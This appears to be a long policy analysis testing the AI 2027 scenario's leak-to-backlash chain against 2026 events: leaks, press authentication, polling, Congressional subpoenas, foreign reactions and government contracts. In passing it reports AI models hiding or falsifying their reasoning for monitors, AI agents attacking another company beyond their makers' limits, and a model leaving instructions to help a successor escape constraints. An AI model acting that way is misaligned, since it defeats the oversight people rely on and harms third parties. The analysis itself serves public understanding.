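Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks OpenAI's reasons for the firings were probably a pretext, because the company gave each researcher a different one at simultaneous meetings. Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers* takes its title from Representative Greg Casar's reaction. The public can't check either side's account, but who is right may not matter much to an employee deciding whether to leak. Within about a month, and without wiretaps or a superhuman investigator, OpenAI had found three people it was willing to fire.

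The firings did not stop staff from talking to reporters. On 24 November, less than eight weeks later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released, and that some of those models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. This is very close to the substance of the memo, but the article covers several models at two companies and doesn't reproduce an internal document.

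Documents also leak. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and Meta confirmed that it was genuine. In the autumn of 2026 a draft federal AI law that Anthropic had been privately promoting leaked. Wiblin's analysis suggests it would override most of the AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York, so the state rules that cover OpenBrain's staff may not last until 2027 in their present form.

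Neither document accused an unreleased AI of plotting against its makers. The Wall Street Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra came closer, since it concerned internal tests of an unreleased model, but it isn't known to be based on a leaked memo. As of December 2026, there is no well-documented case of an employee giving the press a technical memo like OpenBrain's. One reason is probably that few such memos exist. Companies also publish some of this material themselves, and since the autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their offices, so a worried researcher can talk to them before going to the press.

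### How likely is this link?

An estimate has to assume that the memo exists and that OpenBrain's leaders have declined to pause. The ten authors have the strongest motive to leak it and the most to lose. In the example above, which includes their shared fear, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 26%. Suppose another 40 people have read the memo and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak from that group is 18%, and the chance of a leak from either group is about 39%.

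All of these inputs are guesses, but a 40% chance that the memo reaches a newspaper within two months seems about right, and anything from 20% to 65% is defensible. The chance would be near the bottom of that range if the memo had a short distribution list or a classification stamp, and closer to the top if OpenBrain were as loosely guarded as the real companies were in 2026. A reporter is more likely to hear the substance of the memo without getting the document, with a chance of perhaps 60%, because people at AI companies have been much more willing to talk than to hand over documents.

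## Would the press run it, and would the public be outraged?

A newspaper needs to be sure that OpenBrain's researchers wrote the memo before it prints anything. It can publish without knowing whether they are right about Agent-4, as long as it makes clear that the opinion is theirs.

### What a newspaper would check

Reporters usually authenticate a document by comparing it with others they know to be genuine. They check the formatting, job titles, dates and internal jargon, and ask how the source got it. Then they look for other people who have seen it. They also give the company a chance to comment before publication, and companies rarely deny a document they know to be real. Meta, for example, confirmed to Reuters that its leaked chatbot rulebook was genuine.

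These checks failed at CBS News in September 2004, when it broadcast a story about President George W. Bush's military service that relied on memos it could not authenticate. The network then had to apologise and fired the producer.

Authenticating a leaked document can also expose its source. The reporters who received Reality Winner's document showed the government a copy to find out whether it was genuine. Officials noticed creases in the pages and started looking for whoever had printed the report. A careful newspaper would probably quote only short passages of the OpenBrain memo, because a company can trace a leak by giving each reader a slightly different copy.

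The newspaper would have a hard time finding a second source. Perhaps 60 people at OpenBrain have the memo, and the government is tapping their phones. But several documents from one leaker can partly make up for this, and in the story the newspaper has test results as well as the memo.

The reporter would also ask outside alignment researchers what the noise tests and probes mean. None of them has access to Agent-4 or knows it exists, so they could say only that tests like these sometimes give false alarms. The results on biological weapons are easier to check, because an outside evaluator found something similar in Agent-3-mini in July.

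Lawyers would then read the draft, and American law mostly favours the newspaper. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not punish a radio host for broadcasting an illegally recorded phone call, because he had taken no part in the recording and the subject was a matter of public concern. The same reasoning would probably protect a newspaper that only received the memo, but it wouldn't protect one that helped somebody break into OpenBrain's network.

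The lawyers might look harder at the headline, which describes Agent-4 as "Out of Control" when the memo only describes a troubling pattern inferred from odd results. "Insider Warns" attributes the claim to somebody else, which gives the newspaper some protection, though many readers won't notice the distinction. A more cautious editor might have written that OpenBrain's researchers suspect their newest AI of deceiving them. That headline would still be alarming, so the plot doesn't depend on the exaggeration. But the exaggeration makes it easy for OpenBrain to reply that Agent-4 is running normally under supervision, without addressing what the memo says.

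The press has published similar stories on weaker evidence. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery, connected with a project called Q*, that they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter. The November 2026 article by Mills relied on interviews, without a leaked memo. An authentic memo with test results attached would be a stronger story than either.

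### Why the leaker would need proof

Getting a claim published is easier than getting people to believe it. Suppose an OpenBrain researcher posted online that the company's AI was now doing all its research, or that it could design biological weapons. Many readers would assume this was hype, because people have been exaggerating what AI can do for years. More people would probably believe a claim that an AI had already hurt somebody, since reporters could find the victim.

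In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the Washington Post that a chatbot called LaMDA was sentient, and his evidence was a transcript of his conversations with it. The Post's headline was "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life". Experts dismissed the claim, and Google fired him the following month. The story was covered around the world, but the coverage was mostly about Lemoine.

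False leaks make the public less likely to believe a real one. Soon after the Reuters report about Q*, an anonymous letter appeared online claiming that the system could break strong encryption. Nobody authenticated it, but it spread along with the original report. A company that feared whistleblowers could plant false leaks so that the public would have stopped listening by the time a real one came. This is speculation, and companies have little need to do it because people online already post false leaks. By October 2027 in the scenario, anyone with access to Agent-3-mini could write a convincing fake memo in seconds.

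So a whistleblower would need proof, ideally the AI's own outputs, logs of it working without supervision, internal research papers, or more internal correspondence than anyone could plausibly have forged.

The OpenBrain memo is fairly credible as private correspondence, because experts wrote it to colleagues and had no reason to advertise, and the leadership's refusal to pause is hard to explain as marketing. It is weak evidence about Agent-4, though, because outsiders can't repeat the measurements and neuralese leaves no damning transcript to quote. The leak would be stronger if it included the leadership's replies, because anybody can understand that the company read the warning and carried on, even without knowing what a probe is.

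The memo would probably get a better hearing than Lemoine did. In 2026 OpenAI publicly described how its own agents attacked another company, so the idea of an AI acting against its makers' wishes no longer sounds absurd. In the story, OpenBrain's allies respond to the article by talking about the arms race, and many readers would take that as confirmation that the memo was real.

### What officials could do

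OpenBrain would learn of the article when the reporter asked for comment, and would presumably call the White House straight away. The government could ask a court to block publication, but this rarely works for long. In June 1971 the Nixon administration stopped the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, for 15 days before the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper.

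The government did better in 1979, when for about six months it kept the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It relied on a law about nuclear weapons data. No similar law covers AI, and the memo doesn't explain how to build anything. But even 15 days is a long time in the story, because OpenBrain makes about two years' worth of algorithmic progress in that time.

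A private request from the government would be a greater threat to publication than a court order. The New York Times held its report on the government's warrantless wiretapping for about a year, until December 2005, after the White House argued that publication would harm national security. OpenBrain needs a much shorter delay, since Agent-4 finishes its successor in November. Officials would tell the editors that the article would reveal a secret strategic project to China. The editors would have no way of knowing that China had already learned of the plans for Agent-4 from its last spy. A leaker could reduce the risk of a delay by giving the memo to two newspapers, since neither would want to publish second.

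Officials could also let the article run and attack it afterwards. In October 2020 the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic presidential candidate. More than fifty former intelligence officials signed a letter saying the story looked like a Russian operation, while admitting they had no evidence of Russian involvement. The New York Times and the Washington Post authenticated some of the emails about 17 months later.

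The same tactic would suit the White House in October 2027, because Chinese and Russian propaganda bots are spreading the story about Agent-4. An official could truthfully say so and let people conclude that the memo was a forgery. Nobody in AI 2027 tries this, so the leak may be more effective in the story than it would be in reality.

The government can also pursue the reporter's sources. In April 2025 the Justice Department dropped a policy that had mostly kept it from seizing journalists' records in leak investigations. The risk of seizure probably wouldn't stop the article, but it might deter a second source.

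### The scenario's polls and the real ones

The public in AI 2027 dislikes OpenBrain long before it hears of Agent-4. The company's net approval (the share of people who approve minus the share who disapprove) is -35% in July 2027 and approaching -40% in August. Alexander, speaking from memory, told Patel that it fell to "minus 40, minus 50" around this point. The AI Futures Project gives no approval figure for October and instead measures the backlash by the share of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem, which is 20%. In the Slowdown ending, net approval has recovered to -20% by March 2028.

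OpenBrain's approval didn't have much further to fall, so the leak has to affect mainly people's priorities. Someone can disapprove of a company for years without doing anything about it, but naming AI as the country's most important problem means putting it ahead of prices, immigration and the government itself.

The disapproval is easy to believe. According to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026), 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. Semafor reported a Bentley University and Gallup poll in which only 27% of respondents trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Opinion in that poll had also worsened since the previous year, after two years of improvement.

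Heavy users of AI are not much happier about it. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 people about AI's effect on the country. Among heavy users, 34% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. This fits the scenario's July chapter, where people find Agent-3-mini hugely useful but still dislike the company that sells it.

These questions are about AI or about businesses in general, so they are only rough counterparts to OpenBrain's approval rating. The closest figure in size is President Trump's net approval on AI, which was -36% in September 2026. In that poll, 31% of adults approved of how he was handling AI and 67% disapproved.

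The priority figure is much harder to believe. Every month Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, without being prompted to think of AI. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the monthly table of results, has no separate line for AI. The nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, stood at 1% in September 2026, compared with 26% for the government and 17% for the cost of living. Against these figures, 20% would put AI second, behind the government.

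Answers to this question have sometimes jumped quickly. Terrorism reached 46% in October 2001, and the coronavirus reached 45% in April 2020. Race relations reached 19% in June 2020, after millions of people had watched a video of a police officer killing George Floyd. Each jump followed deaths that people had watched or feared could happen to them. A newspaper article about a suspicious pattern in test results would be a much weaker shock.

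The scenario starts from a higher figure than 1%. By October 2027 AIs have taken over many remote jobs, and the news already includes protests over lost jobs, AIs that claim to be sentient and people who fall in love with them. AI could easily be at 8 or 10% before the article appears. The leak would then have to double the figure, which is still a lot but far more plausible than multiplying it by twenty.

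### Did the events of 2026 move opinion?

The Hugging Face attack, the pauses in training and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra are a partial test, because all involved AIs that had exceeded, or might exceed, their makers' limits.

In a YouGov (2026) poll on 9 to 11 May, two months before the attack, 71% of Americans said that AI was advancing too fast. In a similar poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans agreed.

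The best later measure of public opinion is an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults interviewed from 24 to 28 September, described in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. By then the Hugging Face attack had been public for more than two months, and news of OpenAI's latest pause broke during the interviews. The report about GPT-6.1 Astra came out on the last day, so the poll can't measure its effect.

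The apparent fall from 71% to 64% probably means little, because different pollsters using different wording often get different answers. But there is little sign of a surge in concern here.

The two polls differ most among Republicans, 66% of whom chose "too fast" in the spring poll and only 54% in September. Some of this drop may be a real change in opinion, because by September the President was openly arguing against slowing down. If so, it makes the scenario's public outrage less plausible, since a President who has backed OpenBrain all year could persuade a good part of his own party that the memo was a political attack.

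The question about the country's most important problem gives the cleaner comparison because the pollster and the wording stay the same. Gallup (2026) ran its July survey from 1 to 19 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th, so most of the July interviews came before the news. The share of Americans who put technology first was below 0.5% in July and 1% in August and September, so it rose by at most about one percentage point after the attack. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's admission in August that its largest error so far concerned how much the public cares.

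Press coverage seems to have changed more than public opinion. Papers and news agencies covered each incident, and reporters went looking for the arguments inside the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reports on the September poll, describes the danger of AIs escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" but now "a more pressing concern". Four years earlier, newspapers had treated Lemoine as a curiosity. An editor in 2026 would take the OpenBrain memo much more seriously than an editor in 2022, which makes the article more likely to be published but may not make readers much angrier.

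OpenAI and Anthropic also published reports on their own agents' 2026 break-ins and announced what they were changing, which probably reduced the outrage. OpenBrain, by contrast, has hidden an AI from the public and told the President that its systems are fully obedient. People often forgive an accident more easily than a cover-up, so a leak may provoke a stronger reaction than the 2026 incidents did.

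### What people are angry about

Americans object to AI for many reasons, and few polls ask about misalignment directly. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll. Gallup published *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) and *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the unsafe development of AI, asked about harm to humanity as a whole.

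| Subject | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 63% of voters say AI hurts it, 13% say it helps | Balara, April 2026 |
| Job creation | 56% of voters say AI hurts it, 21% say it helps | Balara, April 2026 |
| Own job | 27% of workers fear that technology could make it obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier | Saad, September 2026 |
| Data centres | 70% oppose building one in their area, 48% strongly | Jones, May 2026 |
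| Human control | About 80% call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control | Labow, September 2026 |
| Harm to humanity | 50% think significant harm very likely if companies develop advanced AI without proper safeguards | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |

Human control of AI polls very well when the pollster mentions it. In September it was as popular a priority as protecting workers among both Republicans and Democrats. But agreeing that humans should control AI requires no sacrifice, and it would be strange to say no. When people describe their concerns in their own words, they tend to start with jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about the September poll, said his biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *Terminator*, the film about killer robots, and said he didn't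 know how it would turn out.

Data centres make people angry for different reasons, usually electricity bills, water and noise. The 17% who name the cost of living as the main problem could turn against AI if they blamed it for their bills, but nothing in the memo would lead them to.

The scenario is consistent with this ordering. It attributes OpenBrain's unpopularity in July to the public's view of AI as "a Big Tech plot to steal their jobs". The October article then reveals three things at once: an AI that may be plotting against its makers, an AI that can do most office jobs, and a company that kept it secret. Most readers would understand the news about jobs immediately, so the backlash is likely to be mainly about jobs and secrecy, with misalignment as an additional fear.

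This matters because different complaints call for different responses from the government. In August the White House tries to calm the public with job training and unemployment insurance, and points to a booming stock market. More of the same would be a sensible answer to people who fear for their jobs, and it would leave Agent-4 running. Only anger about misalignment calls for shutting Agent-4 down. So a backlash as large as the one in the story could still put little pressure on the committee to do that.

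In the scenario, OpenBrain's defenders respond that America has to beat China. Congress doesn't accept this argument, and most voters probably wouldn't either. In the September poll, fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to prioritise competition with other countries such as China. A teacher in Utah told the Associated Press that she couldn't see why China's efforts meant that America had to do the same.

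### Would people explain the memo away?

Alexander told Patel that people dismiss each AI failure because they know how training produced it. This fits poorly with the outrage in his own scenario. If he is right, the public should have heard so many stories about misbehaving AIs by October 2027 that one more, with weak evidence, would get little attention.

Both can be true if they concern different people. Those who dismiss each failure as an artefact of training mostly know something about training. In the same interview, Kokotajlo described company staff who say of known misalignment problems, "we're ironing them out. It's no big deal". Most of the public has never heard that explanation, and many people have never heard of the problem. The Future of Life Institute found that just under half of adults could accurately judge whether AIs are able to deceive people, and fewer knew that AIs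 can act to avoid being shut down, so the memo would contain news for the rest.

Both can also be true at different times. In the Race ending, the uproar comes in October, and by November the quick fixes have made the matter seem closed. Alexander's argument explains why the outrage changes so little in that ending.

Neither of these fully removes the difficulty. The Hugging Face attack was far more dramatic than a noise test, and most of the public had no technical explanation ready for it either, yet the number of people who named technology as the country's main problem barely changed. So people can ignore an AI failure without explaining it away, because it didn't happen to them. Alexander's pessimism in the interview fits 2026 better than the massive backlash in his scenario does, at least where the backlash concerns misalignment. He was also less sure of the politics than the scenario's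 precise numbers suggest, since he told Patel that the team was "pretty uncertain" how much opposition would come from civil society.

Kokotajlo's experience is some evidence on the other side, because he was an insider who badly underestimated how the outside world would react. When he refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms in 2024, he expected "a little news story" and some grumbling from people who work on AI safety. Instead, the uproar was large enough to make the company retreat. But that scandal was easy to understand, since a company was threatening to take people's earnings if they criticised it. The secrecy in the OpenBrain story is just as easy to understand, and it is probably the part that would make people angriest.

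### Rough odds

A newspaper that has the memo would probably print a story about it before Agent-4 finishes its successor in November. If the memo isn't classified, the chance is perhaps 90%, because the document is authentic and the story is enormous. If it is classified and the White House asks for a delay, the chance is perhaps 60%. Assuming a 30% chance that it is classified, the overall chance is about 80%. The article would probably be more careful than the one in the scenario.

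The leak would have about a 65% chance of causing public outrage in the sense of several weeks of hostile coverage and enough complaints that politicians feel they have to respond, given how unpopular OpenBrain already is and how much work AIs are already doing. By a stricter standard, that 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem within a month or so, the chance is about 20%. Nearly all of that comes from scenarios where job losses had already brought the figure close to 10%. A leak in September 2026, when the figure was 1%, would have less than a 5% chance of raising it to 20%. If there were a backlash, the chance that the main complaint would be misalignment, rather than jobs or secrecy, is perhaps one in four.

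## Would Congress and foreign governments react as described?

In October 2027, Congress sends subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The legislators most eager to stop AI belong to the opposition party, but the AI Futures Project doesn't say whether that party controls either chamber. If it controlled neither, it generally couldn't issue subpoenas and could do little more than request information by letter.

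### Who can issue a subpoena

House and Senate committees can issue subpoenas. The chairs of most House committees can do so alone, while Senate committees more often need a vote or the agreement of the other party's senior member. The majority party holds the chairs and wins committee votes. A 1928 law lets small groups of members on either of two committees demand information from federal agencies, but the courts have never settled whether it is enforceable, and it doesn't cover private companies.

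After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in August 2026, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker could arrange that, according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026). Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed a 24 August deadline for its internal incident logs and provided only some of them a week later.

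Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts their margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take over on 3 January 2027. The President is a Republican, so in October 2027 the opposition will hold subpoena power in both chambers, as the scenario requires. AI 2027 came out when Republicans held both, but the President's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so a change of control was a reasonable guess. If events move more slowly than in the story and the leak comes in August 2028, the same Congress will still be sitting, though many of its members will be campaigning.

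The incoming Democratic majority is keen to investigate. Senator Ed Markey joked that Congress would need to "plant new forests" for all its subpoenas, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many promised inquiries. But Democrats disagree about who should run them. Some want a special committee on AI, while some future committee chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. A leaked memo would probably lead several committees to subpoena the same documents at once, but few of the people sending the subpoenas would know how to interpret a noise test.

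### How long an answer takes

If a witness ignores a subpoena, the full chamber usually votes to hold them in contempt. It can then ask the Justice Department to prosecute or ask a court to order compliance. In theory it can also arrest the witness itself, but neither chamber has done so since the 1930s.

The other two methods are slow:

- The House committee investigating the 2021 attack on the Capitol subpoenaed Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, in September 2021. Prosecutors charged him 50 days later and he went to prison in July 2024, without ever testifying to the committee.
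- A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a website for classified advertisements, in October 2015. A court ordered the company to comply about ten months later.
- The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019. He answered questions in June 2021.

In the scenario, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week in September 2027. At that pace, it would make more than 40 years of progress in the time the Senate took to get its court order against Backpage.

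Officials and companies can also delay without openly refusing. The President can claim executive privilege to keep his staff's advice confidential, which could cover White House discussions about OpenBrain, though not OpenBrain's own memo. Lawyers usually negotiate over such claims for months, and the Justice Department doesn't prosecute officials who withhold documents on the President's instructions. Because the department answers to the President, it might not prosecute OpenBrain's executives either.

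Classification also slows Congress down. Members don't need security clearances, but their staff do, and officials could insist on closed sessions and heavy redactions. A determined legislator can get around this. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read part of the secret Pentagon Papers into the record of a subcommittee, and the Constitution protected him from prosecution. A senator with a copy of OpenBrain's test results could do the same, even from the minority party.

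A company has no legal right to withhold trade secrets from Congress. In practice, committees negotiate with companies over what to redact and who may read the rest, and OpenBrain's lawyers could easily prolong those negotiations for a month.

Delay matters much less when a witness wants to testify, as OpenBrain's alignment researchers probably would. A subpoena would give them a good defence if the company accused them of breaking a confidentiality agreement, and they could appear within days. So the subpoenas to the alignment team are probably the most valuable ones in the story, unless the government classifies what the researchers know.

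Congress takes longer to question a reluctant witness, even when the majority is serious. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026) describes how three Republican committee chairs responded. They asked for a briefing on 4 November. On the 12th they gave him until the next evening to agree to an interview or receive a subpoena, and they set the interview for 1 December, 33 days after the article. In the scenario, the article appears in the middle of October, so the same delay would put the interview in the second half of November, around the time Agent-4 finishes Agent-5.

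### What Congress did about the incidents of 2026

Congress did not treat the Hugging Face attack with the same urgency. The strongest response came eight weeks after the attack became public, when Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he objected that the outside investigators had been unable to query the internal model behind 95% of the agents' attack activity. He also accused OpenAI of letting its tests continue after it knew the agents were misbehaving. That accusation went further than the investigators' report he was citing, which hadn't established when OpenAI found out.

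Hawley asked for answers to 16 questions, with documents, by 1 October. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply, and no congressional subpoena to any AI developer seems to have become public by early December. As a member of the majority, Hawley had a better chance of getting a subpoena than the House Democrats did.

California moved faster. On 1 October, eleven weeks after the attack became public, its attorney general announced that he had subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. He sued the company in November. Attorneys general from 15 other states were also asking it for information. A version of AI 2027 written today might have California issue the subpoenas.

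Other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked it to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked the company at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed. In November, members of both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, meant to respond rapidly when an AI system malfunctions. It might be useful in the story's October 2027, because its members would at least know whom to contact.

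Most of the bills that advanced were about China. A House committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block some exports of advanced chips. The full House passed another bill on renting chips remotely to foreign users. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that by late November, negotiators were considering chip restrictions for the annual defence bill. This is awkward for the safety team in the story, because the AI policy Congress agrees on most easily is keeping ahead of China, which is also OpenBrain's argument for not pausing.

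Bills about the safety of AI models made less progress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports, while Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues add that her version requires companies to disclose and audit the use of AI to build better AI. That requirement would closely fit OpenBrain, but Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes.

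Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, so stopping AI is already a top priority for some legislators. But in December there was no consensus on what a law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has promised to veto bills from the new Democratic majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

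### Frances Haugen and the limits of a good hearing

The clearest precedent for the leak is the case of Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper began publishing articles about them on 13 September 2021. The documents showed, among other things, that the company's researchers had found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

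Congress reacted quickly. Facebook's head of safety testified on 30 September. Haugen revealed her name on television on 3 October and appeared before a Senate subcommittee two days later, where members of both parties praised her. Facebook had suspended its plans for a children's version of Instagram before either hearing, which suggests that the company responded faster to bad publicity than to any legal threat.

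The two senators who led the hearing introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In September 2026 a children's internet safety bill had still "repeatedly stalled", according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Case | First public report | First testimony to Congress | Federal law |
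|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook documents | 13 September 2021 | 17 days later | None after five years |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 16 July 2026 | None known by early December | None |
| Nvidia's chief executive | 29 October 2026 | About 33 days later | Chip restrictions under negotiation |

Haugen had advantages that an OpenBrain researcher wouldn't have. She had already left the company, none of her documents were classified, and harm to teenagers is easy to understand. But the memo describes a danger to the whole country, from an AI that is about to design its own successor. A researcher willing to appear in public could probably get a hearing almost as fast as she did.

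Congress can sometimes legislate quickly. In March 2020 it passed a relief package of about two trillion dollars two weeks after the President declared an emergency over the coronavirus. But the President wanted that law, both parties wanted to spend the money, and the economy was collapsing.

The scenario's only legislation comes in the Slowdown ending, when Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, which AI 2027 compares to the coronavirus payments. This fits the pattern of Congress finding it easier to send people money than to regulate a technology it doesn't understand. But unemployment in the story has risen by only about a percentage point, so the backlash would have to be the main reason Congress passed the payments.

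In the Race ending, Congress has little time to act. By December 2027 its most powerful members can talk to Agent-5, and almost everyone with access uses it for hours every day. Agent-5 also trades favours among them. A committee that started fighting for documents in October would therefore still be waiting for them when its chair began taking advice from Agent-5, the successor to the AI described in the memo.

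### Would the rest of the world demand a pause?

It is easy to believe that European leaders would accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI, because their governments would have first learned from a newspaper that the most dangerous system in the world was running.

A European summit within weeks is also plausible, since the EU's leaders can meet within days when alarmed. The wider coalition, in which India, Israel, Russia and China join the demand for a pause, is much harder to believe. Britain's first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, took about five months to organise. China, India and Israel signed its declaration, which warned of serious harm from advanced AI but did not call for a pause. Russia did not take part.

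These countries also want different things. Russia would have to side with European governments that have imposed sanctions on it since 2022. Israel relies on American weapons and diplomatic support, so it has strong reasons to complain in private. China would benefit so obviously from a pause that Washington could easily dismiss its support for one.

The events of 2026 were a milder test, and governments mostly responded by asking questions and starting discussions. Australia opened an inquiry into OpenAI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The Council is a poor place to demand a pause from an American company, because the United States can veto its resolutions.

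Two days later, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about superintelligence, according to Axios. These direct dealings between China and Washington fit the Race ending's November chapter, where China's leader offers concessions in exchange for a pause, better than the October summits. They also differ from the story's August, when Chinese overtures about arms control lead nowhere. With a working channel, Beijing might contact Washington before joining any summit.

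The EU's system for reporting incidents works at least to some degree, since OpenAI reported the hijacking of the German wiki. But an EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. No foreign response in 2026 amounted to a demand that the United States stop.

Even a united demand would have little force. The EU could restrict OpenBrain's products in Europe, but by then OpenBrain cares more about its internal research than its sales. Europe's strongest source of leverage is probably ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Cutting off those machines would hurt chip production over the following year or two, but the hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 would keep running on chips OpenBrain already had.

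### Estimates for each step

These estimates assume that the article has come out and caused several weeks of public anger. "In time" means before Agent-4 finishes Agent-5, roughly a month after the article.

| Step | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| Committees demand documents or testimony from OpenBrain within a month | 95% |
| At least one committee issues a subpoena within a month | 65% |
| An alignment researcher testifies in time, publicly or in private | 40% |
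| The administration hands over its internal records in time | 5% |
| Congress passes a law restricting Agent-4 by the end of 2027 | 1% |
| Congress passes payments for displaced workers within six months | 10% |
| Several European leaders condemn the United States publicly | 85% |
| A European summit calls for a pause within a month | 25% |
| China publicly calls for a pause within a month | 50% |
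| India, Israel, Russia and China all join a European demand for a pause | 3% |

The estimate for subpoenas is well below the one for demands because committees usually make a voluntary request first, and the threat of a subpoena is often enough, as it seems to have been with Huang. The estimate for the researcher's testimony is the least certain. It would rise to perhaps 60% if the memo were unclassified and fall to about 15% if the government classified it and threatened to prosecute anyone who discussed it. The testimony would also matter most to the story, because the Oversight Committee would know that the researchers it was about to overrule had already explained their concerns to Congress.

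## Would the White House set up a joint committee, and would it act on the memo?

Congress can make things difficult for OpenBrain in October 2027, but it can't realistically change how the company uses Agent-4 before Agent-5 arrives. Only OpenBrain and the White House can do that in time. In AI 2027 they do it together through the Oversight Committee, which they create by amending a contract.

### What the contract can compel

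The contract is an "other transaction" agreement from late 2026, when the Department of Defense starts paying OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. Congress first allowed these agreements for NASA in 1958 and later for the Pentagon, partly to attract companies that wouldn't accept ordinary procurement rules. Most of those rules don't apply, so the two sides negotiate the terms. The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that it isn't at all confident about this detail and chose it to be concrete. It was a good guess, since the Pentagon signed an agreement of this type with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out.

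The President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's government contract in February 2027, and the rule about security clearances follows in May. By October, officials are used to getting what they want from OpenBrain by changing the contract, and another amendment needs two signatures and no vote in Congress.

The problem is that OpenBrain would also have to sign. An ordinary defence contract usually lets the government order some changes on its own, but an other transaction agreement does so only if the company accepted that power at the start. If OpenBrain refused to set up a committee, the government could stop paying, end the agreement or sue over promises the company had already made, but it couldn't use the contract to force executives to share decision-making.

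The law behind these agreements also covers only research and prototypes, so a clause covering everything OpenBrain does with its own AIs would stretch it. That probably wouldn't matter much, because when both sides have agreed, hardly anyone else, except perhaps the company's shareholders, can get a court to hear an objection.

Once OpenBrain signed, the amendment could be quite powerful. It could commit the company not to run Agent-4 without approval from a majority of the committee, and an executive who ignored the committee would breach a Pentagon contract in the middle of a national scandal. It wouldn't bind OpenBrain's rivals.

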